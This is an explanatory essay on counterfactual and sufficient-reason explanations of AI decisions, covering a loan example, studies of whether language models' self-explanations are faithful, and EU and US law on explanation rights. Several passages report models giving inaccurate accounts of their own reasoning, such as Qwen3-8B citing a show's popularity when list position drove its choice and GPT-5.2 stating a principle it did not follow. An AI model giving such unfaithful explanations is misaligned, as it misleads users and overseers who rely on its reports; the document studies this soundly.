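Computer scientists have exact counterparts for these ideas. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features whose actual values fix the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can change the output while all the others keep their actual values. A set is minimal if none of its features is superfluous.

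Suppose a lender approves an application if income is high and, in addition, either debt is low or the applicant has been in her job for a long time. Someone with a low income, a high debt and a new job applies, and the lender refuses her. This is what each change would do:

| Features changed | Decision |
|---|---|
| Income only, debt only or job only | Refused |
| Debt and job | Refused |
| Income and debt | Approved |
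| Income and job | Approved |
| All three | Approved |

The two contrastive sets are {income, debt} and {income, job}. The two sufficient reasons for the refusal are her low income alone and the combination of her high debt and new job. An explanation that cited only her low income would be true and very robust. But if she took it as advice and raised only her income, the lender would refuse her again.

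The sufficient reasons and the contrastive sets determine each other. A set of features fixes the output exactly when no change to the remaining features can flip it. It must therefore contain at least one feature from every contrastive set, which makes it a hitting set. Income is in both {income, debt} and {income, job}, so it is enough by itself. Without income, a hitting set needs both debt and job. The hitting sets with no unnecessary features are therefore {income} and {debt, job}, the two sufficient reasons. Applying the same calculation to the sufficient reasons gives back the contrastive sets. Someone who knows every contrastive set can therefore work out every sufficient reason without running the model again, but a single counterfactual isn't enough.

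For our applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20, changing either number can get her the loan, so {income} and {debt} are both contrastive sets. The only set that includes a feature from each is {income, debt}, so her only sufficient reason is her whole application, which is no more informative than the list of exact figures. Ranges are more informative, because every applicant with an income below 40 and a debt of at least 20 scores below 30, and so the same description guarantees refusal for many people.

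A counterfactual is both contrastive and robust when the features it changes, at their new values, guarantee the new output as long as the other features stay within a stated range. An income of 50 meets this condition for debts up to 40. If debts had no upper limit, no income would meet it, because a large enough debt would lead to rejection at any income. So a lender can't promise every applicant a fixed target income and also guarantee that it will be enough whatever happens to her debt.

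The other features may also respond to the change. If the applicant has to borrow 3 to buy a car for a better-paid job, her debt will be 23, and she will need an income of 41.5 instead of 40. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) defines sufficient and counterfactual explanations within causal models for this reason. Causal models let us distinguish a value that is enough however the other features are set from one that is enough once they have responded as they naturally would. For the loan, the second requirement is usually easier to meet and closer to what she needs to know.

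Checking a sufficient reason exactly can take a lot of computation. If it leaves 15 yes-or-no features free, there are 32,768 combinations to check. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez relax the requirement with effective complexity, the number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected error below a tolerance $\epsilon$ while the rest vary. A low number means that most features can change freely with little effect. But the tolerance applies to the average error, so an explanation can meet it and still fail for some inputs. If 2 per cent of applicants have debts above 40, an income of 50 meets the relaxed requirement at a tolerance of 5 per cent, even though those 2 per cent don't get the loan.

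### The rule behind a counterfactual

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, denies that a counterfactual alone is a full explanation. Following Woodward, he also requires a generalisation that gives the right output for the actual input and for at least one input with a different output. "If the ball had been slower, the window wouldn't have broken" seems to explain something because we supply the rule ourselves, that glass breaks when the ball exceeds a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a different mass, the window wouldn't have broken" may be just as true, since the ball would have fallen short if the mass were large enough, but it explains very little to someone who can't see that connection.

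Most people told that "an income of 40 would have got you the loan" will assume that more income is always better. That is true of the loan rule, but a network might approve an income of 40 and refuse 45. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a system that advised on insulin doses. People who saw two counterfactual cases were no better than people who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, so the evidence only partly supports Buijsman. He reports the experimenters' suggestion that the rules didn't improve prediction because each covered a single decision and was therefore too narrow.

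Even methods that return both a rule and a counterfactual can leave the outcome unclear for some inputs. In one example, from a method called LORE, the rule denies a loan to a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and the counterfactual grants it above 900. Neither specifies the decision at an income of 850.

Feature attributions do worse by this definition. Buijsman holds that they identify the relevant features but not how the output depends on them. LIME and SHAP also don't let the user choose a foil, and often compare the output with the model's average. Buijsman's judgement seems too harsh in simple cases. A reader who has the loan rule's gradient of (1, −0.5), the applicant's score of 28 and the threshold of 30 can work out the decision for every possible application. But a reader can't tell from a gradient how far it applies. The sine function's slope of 11, for example,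 predicts the output well only for tiny changes in the input.

Among explanations that pass, Buijsman counts one as deeper if it answers more questions about what would have happened otherwise. It can do so by using more abstract variables, being broader or being more accurate. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "it pecked because the light was red" is better than "because the light was scarlet", which wrongly suggests that it wouldn't peck at crimson. But an explanation can be too abstract. If the pigeon also pecks when it gets food or a tickle on the chin, "it pecked because of something stimulating" covers every case but is a worse explanation. He therefore asks for variables that are as abstract as possible without bringing in alternatives that are irrelevant to the case. For the loan, "your application fell in the rejection region" is too abstract in the same way.

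For Buijsman, an explanation is also broader if it applies to other models. One image classifier recognised a fish, the tench, by the fingers holding it, because anglers like to be photographed with their catch. The explanation that training rewards any feature that correlates with the label in the data applies both to this classifier and to a recruitment system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. Buijsman accepts that covering more models isn't always an improvement, and leaves open which models are relevant.

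When the question is about a lender's decision, the Rashomon set is a natural choice of models for an explanation to cover. Advice that works for every model in that set, such as raising both copies of the income above the average, also works for the deployed model. An attribution averaged over the set may not be true of the deployed model. A sufficient condition can hold for more models by requiring more than the deployed model needs, and still be true of that model.

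### Networks as mathematical objects

Causal language may not be strictly correct for a network. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that a trained network is an abstract object, like other software. Electrical signals in a particular computer cause one another, but the function that the computer evaluates has no causes or effects. He thinks people who ask why a model gave some output are asking about the function. A faulty chip could change what the lender's computer prints without changing what the model's output should have been.

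Counterfactuals still apply here, because the output still depends on the input. The difficulty is that we want the income to explain the refusal, not the reverse. In physics, causation gives the direction, but an equation can be read either way. Counterfactual search methods make this worse, because they start from a desired output and calculate the nearest input that produces it. "If the output had been approval, the income would have been 40" then seems as acceptable as its converse.

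Buijsman takes the missing direction from the order of execution. Any computer running the model needs the input before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output during the run wouldn't change the input. This works for individual outputs, but not for everything people want to explain about models. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no classifier can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, except in special cases such as two groups with the same rate of positive outcomes. The theorem explains why a classifier that is fair by one definition is unfair by another, but it has no place in a program's order of execution. Buijsman concludes that such explanations must get their direction from something else.

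The theorem is also about as robust as an explanation can be, because it holds for every classifier, however it is trained. It includes a contrast with groups whose rates are equal, but it can't explain why one applicant was unlucky.

If a model is a function, then in one sense retraining never makes a counterfactual false. The old function will always approve an income of 40 with a debt of 20, even after the lender stops using it. Advice that named the model version would therefore stay correct, but it would be useless once the lender updated the model.

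### Does contrast add anything?

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben proposed that contrastive questions are not a separate kind of question, because explaining why P rather than Q amounts to explaining P and not-Q. A classifier returns one class at a time, so "cat" implies "not dog". On Ruben's view, explaining why the network chose "cat" would therefore also explain why it did not choose the foil, "dog".

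Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, denies that contrastive questions reduce to plain ones in this way. For the cat picture, the answer to "why cat rather than dog?" is the whiskers, while the answer to "why cat rather than lizard?" is mainly the fur. If both questions were really "why cat?", the same answer should work for both.

A foil adds no new fact about the network, since anyone who has the attributions of all the logits can get every contrast by subtraction. This partly supports a defender of Ruben, who could say that the complete explanation of "cat" includes the fur and the whiskers, and that a foil merely picks out the part somebody wants to hear. But the complete explanation of an output from a large network is the entire calculation, which nobody can use, so most of the effort in explaining the output goes into choosing the relevant part. Single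 logits are also a poor source for the complete explanation, since they can contain an arbitrary term shared by all the logits.

People also ask about contrasts between two actual cases, rather than between alternative outcomes for one input. An applicant may want to know why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski treat this as a question about a difference, namely why she was refused rather than approved like him. If they have the same debt but she earns 38 and he earns 45, the difference in income is the answer. If he also earns 38 and the model's output differs because of his postcode, a counterfactual that varies only income won't show the reason.

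### When a fragile explanation is the right one

The best case against robustness comes from debugging. Suppose a bank's software used to record missing incomes as exactly 38, and many of those applicants defaulted. A network trained on these records has learned to refuse anyone with an income of exactly 38, while approving similar applicants at 37.9 and 38.1. For a man with an income of 38 and a debt of 10, the closest counterfactual is "with an income of 38.1 you would have got the loan". An engineer seeing this would suspect a fault at once. A method that required a margin might suggest 39 instead, and an attribution averaged over nearby incomes would hardly show the fault.

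An engineer can also learn something from an attribution that explains very little. Buijsman gives the example of a classifier that is supposed to detect tanks but turns out to rely on the sky. The attribution map reveals that something is wrong, even though it doesn't show how the sky affects the output.

In the case of the missing incomes, one can reply that the explanation starts with the sensitive counterfactual. To repair the model, the engineer has to know how far the fault extends. She will try other debts, jobs and ages, and find that none of them matters. Then she will try other incomes, and find that the fault occurs only at 38. Marchionni and Ylikoski describe the same two tasks in work with social simulations. Robustness analysis finds the assumptions that make no difference to a result, and explanatory analysis finds those that do. The engineer can now say that the network refuses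 every application with an income of exactly 38. This explanation is precise because it specifies the income, and robust because it holds for any value of the other features.

The reply works less well for adversarial images. When an invisible change spread over a whole image flips the network's decision, there may be no short rule that covers the case. The engineer can list the changed values exactly, but the list may be useless for the next picture. Buijsman would look for a broader generalisation about why networks have such weaknesses. That might help the engineer train a better network, but she would still need the list to reproduce the failure and check that the new network doesn't share it.

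## Can language models' answers be explained by counterfactuals that hold?

A loan form has a fixed set of fields, so changing the income to 40 specifies one new input. A language model reads free text, so nobody can list all the ways of editing a prompt, and there is no agreed distance for deciding which edit is the smallest. The output also varies, because the software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A counterfactual can therefore often claim only that an edit would make an answer less likely, not that it would prevent it.

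Unlike the loan rule, a language model can answer questions about itself. A user can ask what would have changed its answer, and the reply is a self-generated counterfactual. This is easy to get, but it is just more output from the same network, and it remains untested until someone runs the model on the changed input.

### Asking the model for a counterfactual

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked such replies on tasks small enough to run the model on every possible input. In the income task, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from their age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels), which gives 80 × 24 = 1,920 inputs. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, have four features each and a similar number of inputs. The predictions for all the inputs map the whole decision boundary, so the researchers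 knew the closest counterfactual in every case.

After each prediction, they asked the model to change the input so that it would have predicted the opposite. They then tested the changed input $z'$ in a new conversation, where the earlier answer couldn't influence the result. For valid counterfactuals, they measured how much further $z'$ was from the original input $z$ than the closest counterfactual $z_{\min}$:

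$$\text{excess distance} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_{\min})$$

The distance $d$ averages the changes in the features, each as a share of that feature's range, so the largest possible distance is 1.

In one version the prompt simply asked for a counterfactual, and in the other it asked for the smallest possible change:

| | Any counterfactual | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Average validity, income task | 97.1% | 36.3% |
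| Found the exact closest counterfactual, all tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for OpenAI's o3 (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

For our loan applicant, the first kind of answer might be "an income of 100", and the second "an income of 39". When o3 had to change a house so that its own prediction of the price would be above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time. That answer is valid, but it would be valid for almost any sensible model of house prices, so it reveals very little about how o3 predicts them.

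The small excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look. They are calculated only for valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is valid only if the original input was already close to the decision boundary. They also don't show how far the invalid counterfactuals were from crossing it.

An input very near the decision boundary may get a different prediction when the task is worded differently, so a counterfactual that narrowly fails under one wording could be valid under another. Mayne and colleagues checked this on the income task by collecting predictions from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, under 50 wordings. The predictions varied only in a narrow band along the boundary, and 91.4 per cent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Most of the invalid counterfactuals must therefore have stopped short of the band, at least for this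 model and task.

Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either. When asked which of four houses was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time. But in 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no attempt by the model to predict its own answers. The traces often treated the boundary as belonging to some external model. Telling the model to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation.

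The seven models in the study date from mid-2024 to April 2025, so current models may have quite different rates. Among the seven, more capable models were not clearly better at the task. A user who can run the model can search for a counterfactual without relying on the model's explanation. If only age varies and the prediction flips just once across 80 ages, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds the boundary in at most seven runs.

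### Higher validity on an easier test

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also asked for minimal edits but got much higher validity from large models. They tested ten open-weight models from 2024, in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. On the reviews, validity was between 3 and 6 per cent for the smallest Llama model, depending on the prompt, and between 82 and 96 per cent for the largest. Across all settings, each doubling in model size went with a rise in validity of about 12 percentage points.

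The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured minimality by how much of the text stayed the same and didn't map the decision boundary. In a sample from their prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The edit keeps the sentence structure but reverses all three complaints, when reversing one or two might have been enough. So these counterfactuals may overshoot, as the unconstrained ones did on the small tables. The prompts also refer to "the classifier", and a model can succeed by using information about what positive reviews look like, without using any information about itself.

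The effect of model size is also compatible with the earlier result. Most of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found came below 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model used on the small tables. Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters had similar validity.

The same trade-off between validity and minimality seems to occur here. In one version of the prompt, the model first listed the words responsible for its prediction and then changed only those. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, this raised the edited text's closeness to the original from 0.78 to 0.89 but lowered validity from 94 to 83 per cent. The edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence, so someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred the less valid ones. The trade-off isn't universal, since this prompt increased validity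 for some smaller models.

### Editing the prompt and sampling again

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, look for counterfactuals by experiment instead. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question to determine whether a response shows it. An agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and counts again how many show the behaviour.

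In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. With the values 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, leaving the calculation as it was, only 1 of 30 responses had the error. The agent tried other edits too:

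| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both parameters renamed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Both renamed, to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | about 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | about 7% |
| Comment added to explain what both parameters do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The foil here is the correct range, and the parameter names account for most of the difference. Renaming either parameter removes most of the errors, so each name alone is roughly a contrastive set, and the mistake largely depends on having both names together. The edits that made little difference are just as useful, because without the last row one might have blamed the surrounding script.

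Such experiments can also show that the reason a model gives for its choice is false. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. Moving the show from the top of the list to the bottom reduced its appearances to 4 in 30.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) deals with random output without resampling. It keeps a response fixed and runs the model on it twice, once after the original prompt and once after the edited one. Comparing the next-token probabilities at each position shows where the edit matters, with no sampling noise. But the comparison covers only that fixed response. If the edit would have changed the response from the first sentence, one still has to sample to find out what the model would have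 answered.

### When does an edit count as changing the behaviour?

With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{30}+\frac{0.25}{30}} \approx 0.13$$

A measured change of 10 or 15 percentage points may therefore be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard experiments with changes in between. This keeps most sampling errors out of the labels, but it removes edits with moderate effects, which are probably the hardest to predict.

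Karvonen and colleagues also filter out behaviour that changes with trivial rewording. For example, the main character of a story might be named Sarah under one wording and Anna under another. The change is real, but they don't expect a reader to predict it from any property of the model that can currently be put into words, so it would make a poor test of explanations.

Each claim describes an edit by its purpose, such as changing an athlete to a musician, which can be done in many ways. A separate agent therefore redid each edit from scratch, and the researchers kept the roughly 90 per cent of claims that gave the same result. This resembles testing whether loan advice still works when the applicant follows it inexactly. The researchers also dropped edits that changed several things at once.

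The largest filter removed between a third and two thirds of the claims because they lacked a concrete mechanism. The system therefore could not identify a specific cause for much of the unexpected behaviour it found. The remaining claims are a good test of explanations, but they make language models look easier to explain than they are.

### Reading activations, and learning from experiments

Karvonen and colleagues used the filtered claims to test three tools for explaining Gemma 3 27B. All three read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. A language model acting as predictor read the conversation and the proposed edit, with or without access to one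 of the tools, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The scores below are the chance that a true claim gets a higher estimate than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With oracle | With language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
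| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, even with a second model or without the filters. This is probably because the tools' output usually covers both the feature that the edit changes and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, the language autoencoder's descriptions included the connection only three times.

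A description without that connection can mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had leaned towards the right answer before it was given the descriptions.

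Despite these results, the activations may still contain the information. The predictors could only read the activations, not alter them, and better tools might recover the connection. The claims could also be settled by editing the prompt, whereas people most want such tools for questions that no edit can answer.

Training models on the experiments worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both then predicted the effects of new edits substantially better, including edits to simulated conversations of a kind absent from the training data. Their scores came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which was given the same conversations.

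The improvement carried over to a different test, in which users stated their own opinion before asking the model to judge a moral dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes when asked whether removing the opinion would change its judgement. After training, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, identifying only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

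The trained models had probably not learned to introspect. When Qwen3-8B and a Llama model were trained on the same claims about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Both apparently learned from the training records how that model tends to behave.

### Do self-explanations help an observer?

Predicting the effect of one stated edit is a narrow skill. People more often ask a model why it gave an answer, and the reply can be useful even if it doesn't include a counterfactual. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured its usefulness by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. The observer, another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the new answer. It does this with and without the explanation. The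 researchers then divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The study covered 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2025, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the possible gain. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent, which is 10.8 of a possible 29.6 points, or 36.5 per cent of the possible gain.

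Most of this help did not depend on the explanation coming from the model itself. Observers also received explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. The model's own explanations helped more in all five model families, so they do seem to contain something specific to the model.

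In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation, and the researchers call these explanations highly misleading. Some of them may not have caused the errors, because the definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation. Others clearly did mislead. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

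Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and older models such as GPT-4. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when a weaker language model acted as the observer and 15 when a stronger one did. On one type of question, the weaker observer scored only 40.5 per cent without explanations, which is worse than chance. The observers could apparently decline to guess, so part of the weaker one's gain may come from guessing more often.

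Explanations helped people much less. With them, 28 participants' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants dropped a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that didn't determine the model's answer. One reasoned that, because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would answer that police officers are in danger.

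Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of their two Qwen models. Training those models to write explanations based on the experiments helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results differ from the positive ones because the tasks differ. A model that classifies patients by a dozen features can name the ones that matter, but a strange mistake in a long conversation could have almost any cause.

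### Better predictions from a misplaced boundary

It may seem odd that models whose minimal counterfactuals mostly fail can still give explanations that help observers. The loan rule shows how both can be true. Suppose the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 20 gets the explanation "your income was too low, and 39 would have been enough". An observer has to predict the decision for ten changed applications:

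| Changed applications | Model's decision | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with only a new postcode | Refused | 3 | 6 |
| Two with an income of 39 or 39.5 | Refused | 0 | 0 |
| Two with an income of 45 or 50 | Approved | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 8 |

The normalised gain is 3/5, or 60 per cent, higher than any of the 18 models in the study achieved overall, even though the counterfactual in the explanation is false. Learning that the postcode is irrelevant was enough to improve the observer's score.

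Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Without explanations, the three open-weight observers predicted a change in 30 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations cut that share to between 15 and 20 per cent. Two stronger observers made fewer such errors without explanations and improved less.

The test could hardly have detected a slightly misplaced boundary, because Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped numerical features into broad ranges. In the income task, everyone aged 25 to 54 was treated as the same age, so an explanation that put the boundary at 35 instead of 45 would have done equally well. On the small tables, where Mayne, Kearns and colleagues varied age by single years, the same mistake would have made a counterfactual invalid.

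*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models answering clinical questions, also distinguishes between explaining the current decision and understanding how the decision boundary changes. A doctor who wants to know whether a model used blood pressure at all may get a useful answer by asking it. If the answer includes a claim that a reading of 125 would have changed the prediction, she should run the model on that reading several times before relying on the number.

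## What do the people affected, and the law, require?

People turned down for a loan or a job usually can't rerun the model to check a counterfactual they doubt, as a doctor can, so they have to rely on the explanation the lender or employer gives them. What they need from it depends on what they want to do next.

### Understanding, contesting and trying again

Suppose the lender's records give our applicant an income of 38 and a debt of 20, but she really earns 41. Under the loan rule, correcting the record would raise her score to 31, enough for approval. If the lender tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of 40, she can see that the mistake decided her case. If it tells her that an income of 50 would have been enough, that is also true and much safer as advice, but she may conclude that correcting the record is pointless. The margin that makes the advice safer can therefore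 hide a good reason to contest the decision.

If the record is right and she plans to apply again next year, last year's model matters only as a guide to next year's model.

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right | What it should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | The main reasons, well enough to predict similar decisions | A second run of the explanation software, small differences in her details |
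| Contesting the decision | The model that decided, applied to the data it used | A second run of the explanation software |
| Changing the next outcome | The model that will decide next time | Retraining, imprecise execution, changes in her other circumstances |

Contesting a lender's decision requires the lender to keep the model that made it. Otherwise nobody can check what that model would have decided with a corrected income. The explanation doesn't have to be true of later models.

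Recourse is harder to promise for jobs than for loans. A rejected candidate's next application will be for another vacancy, perhaps with an employer who uses another model. If the employer interviews the ten candidates with the highest scores, the cut-off also depends on who else applies, so nothing in a candidate's own data can guarantee her an interview.

### What EU data protection law requires

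The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, explained what this means in the case of a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

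The Court held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. The company must therefore explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough.

The judgment also permits counterfactual explanations but doesn't require them. The Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court didn't say that the change had to be the smallest possible. Its wording also concerns a decision already made, so "An income of 40 would have got you the loan" can meet this standard even if the lender replaced its model the next day.

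The Court came closest to addressing unstable explanations when it considered the two conflicting results. If the real assessment differed from the one the company reported to CK, the company has to explain the difference. An expert for the Austrian court had wanted more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. With that list, she could have checked whether the company's account was consistent with its treatment of other people. The Court's answer doesn't require the list. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

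CK's case also shows that contesting a decision can take years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her a better explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. A company that retrains its model every year would have replaced it several times by then.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which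 include recruitment and credit scoring, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the Act it has applied since August 2026.

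A lender could still argue that the right doesn't yet cover its model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. If that exemption extends to Article 86, an applicant could have no right under that article to an explanation of an old model until the lender significantly redesigns it.

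Article 86 doesn't specify what should happen to an explanation after a model update. The AI Act Service Desk's general guidance is that a system's evolution has no legal implications in principle, though a substantial modification of a high-risk system may require a new conformity assessment. That assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements and doesn't cover whether old advice to applicants still works.

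Consumer groups haven't made this a central demand either. In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, asks for explanations that help people to complain and that companies offer without being asked. It also says that consumers shouldn't get contradictory information under different laws. It doesn't ask for advice that stays valid after a model is retrained.

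### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that are factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, so a notice can be lawful without telling her what to change or by how much.

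The commentary also lets lenders choose the background. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another compares her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed under the loan rule have an average income of 36 and an average debt of 12:

| Comparison group | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
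|---|---|---|
| All applicants (income 40, debt 16) | −2 | −2 |
| Applicants who only just passed (income 36, debt 12) | +2 | −4 |

The lender would give both income and debt as reasons if it used the first group for comparison, but only debt if it used the second. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons, and neither would have to tell her which group it had used.

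None of these EU and US rules expressly requires that a second request produce the same explanation, or that an explanation stay true after the model changes. They all concern a past decision, which suits contesting better than recourse. But a duty to be accurate limits how much explanations can vary at random. If two runs of SHAP give an applicant top-three lists with no feature in common, as happened in the German Credit data, a US lender would struggle to show that either list included every principal reason. An attribution averaged over many retrained models has a similar problem under the GDPR, because it may not describe the procedure that the company "actually applied" to the applicant.

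### What people take from a counterfactual

Even an accurate counterfactual can mislead people about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too, and also got a counterfactual for each factor. For example, they were told that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

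People who saw the counterfactuals were more willing than either of the other groups to recommend the changes as a way to earn more (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). But their belief that the factors predict salary was not significantly stronger than that of the group that saw only the prediction (p = 0.36). The counterfactuals seem to have changed people's beliefs about what would raise Tom's pay, rather than about what is correlated with high pay.

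The effect was fairly small, and the researchers had invented the counterfactuals, all of which made the factor look helpful. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. In that experiment, a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, reduced the recommendations to about the level of the group that saw only the prediction.

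The distinction works a little differently for a loan, because the lender's model determines whether our applicant gets the money, whereas Tom's salary doesn't depend on what the system predicts. Advice to close an old account is useful to her if doing so would change the decision, even if it makes her no better at repaying. She would be misled only if she took it to mean that she could then afford the debt. A note like the one in the experiment might prevent that misunderstanding, but it would have to make clear that closing the account could still get her the loan.

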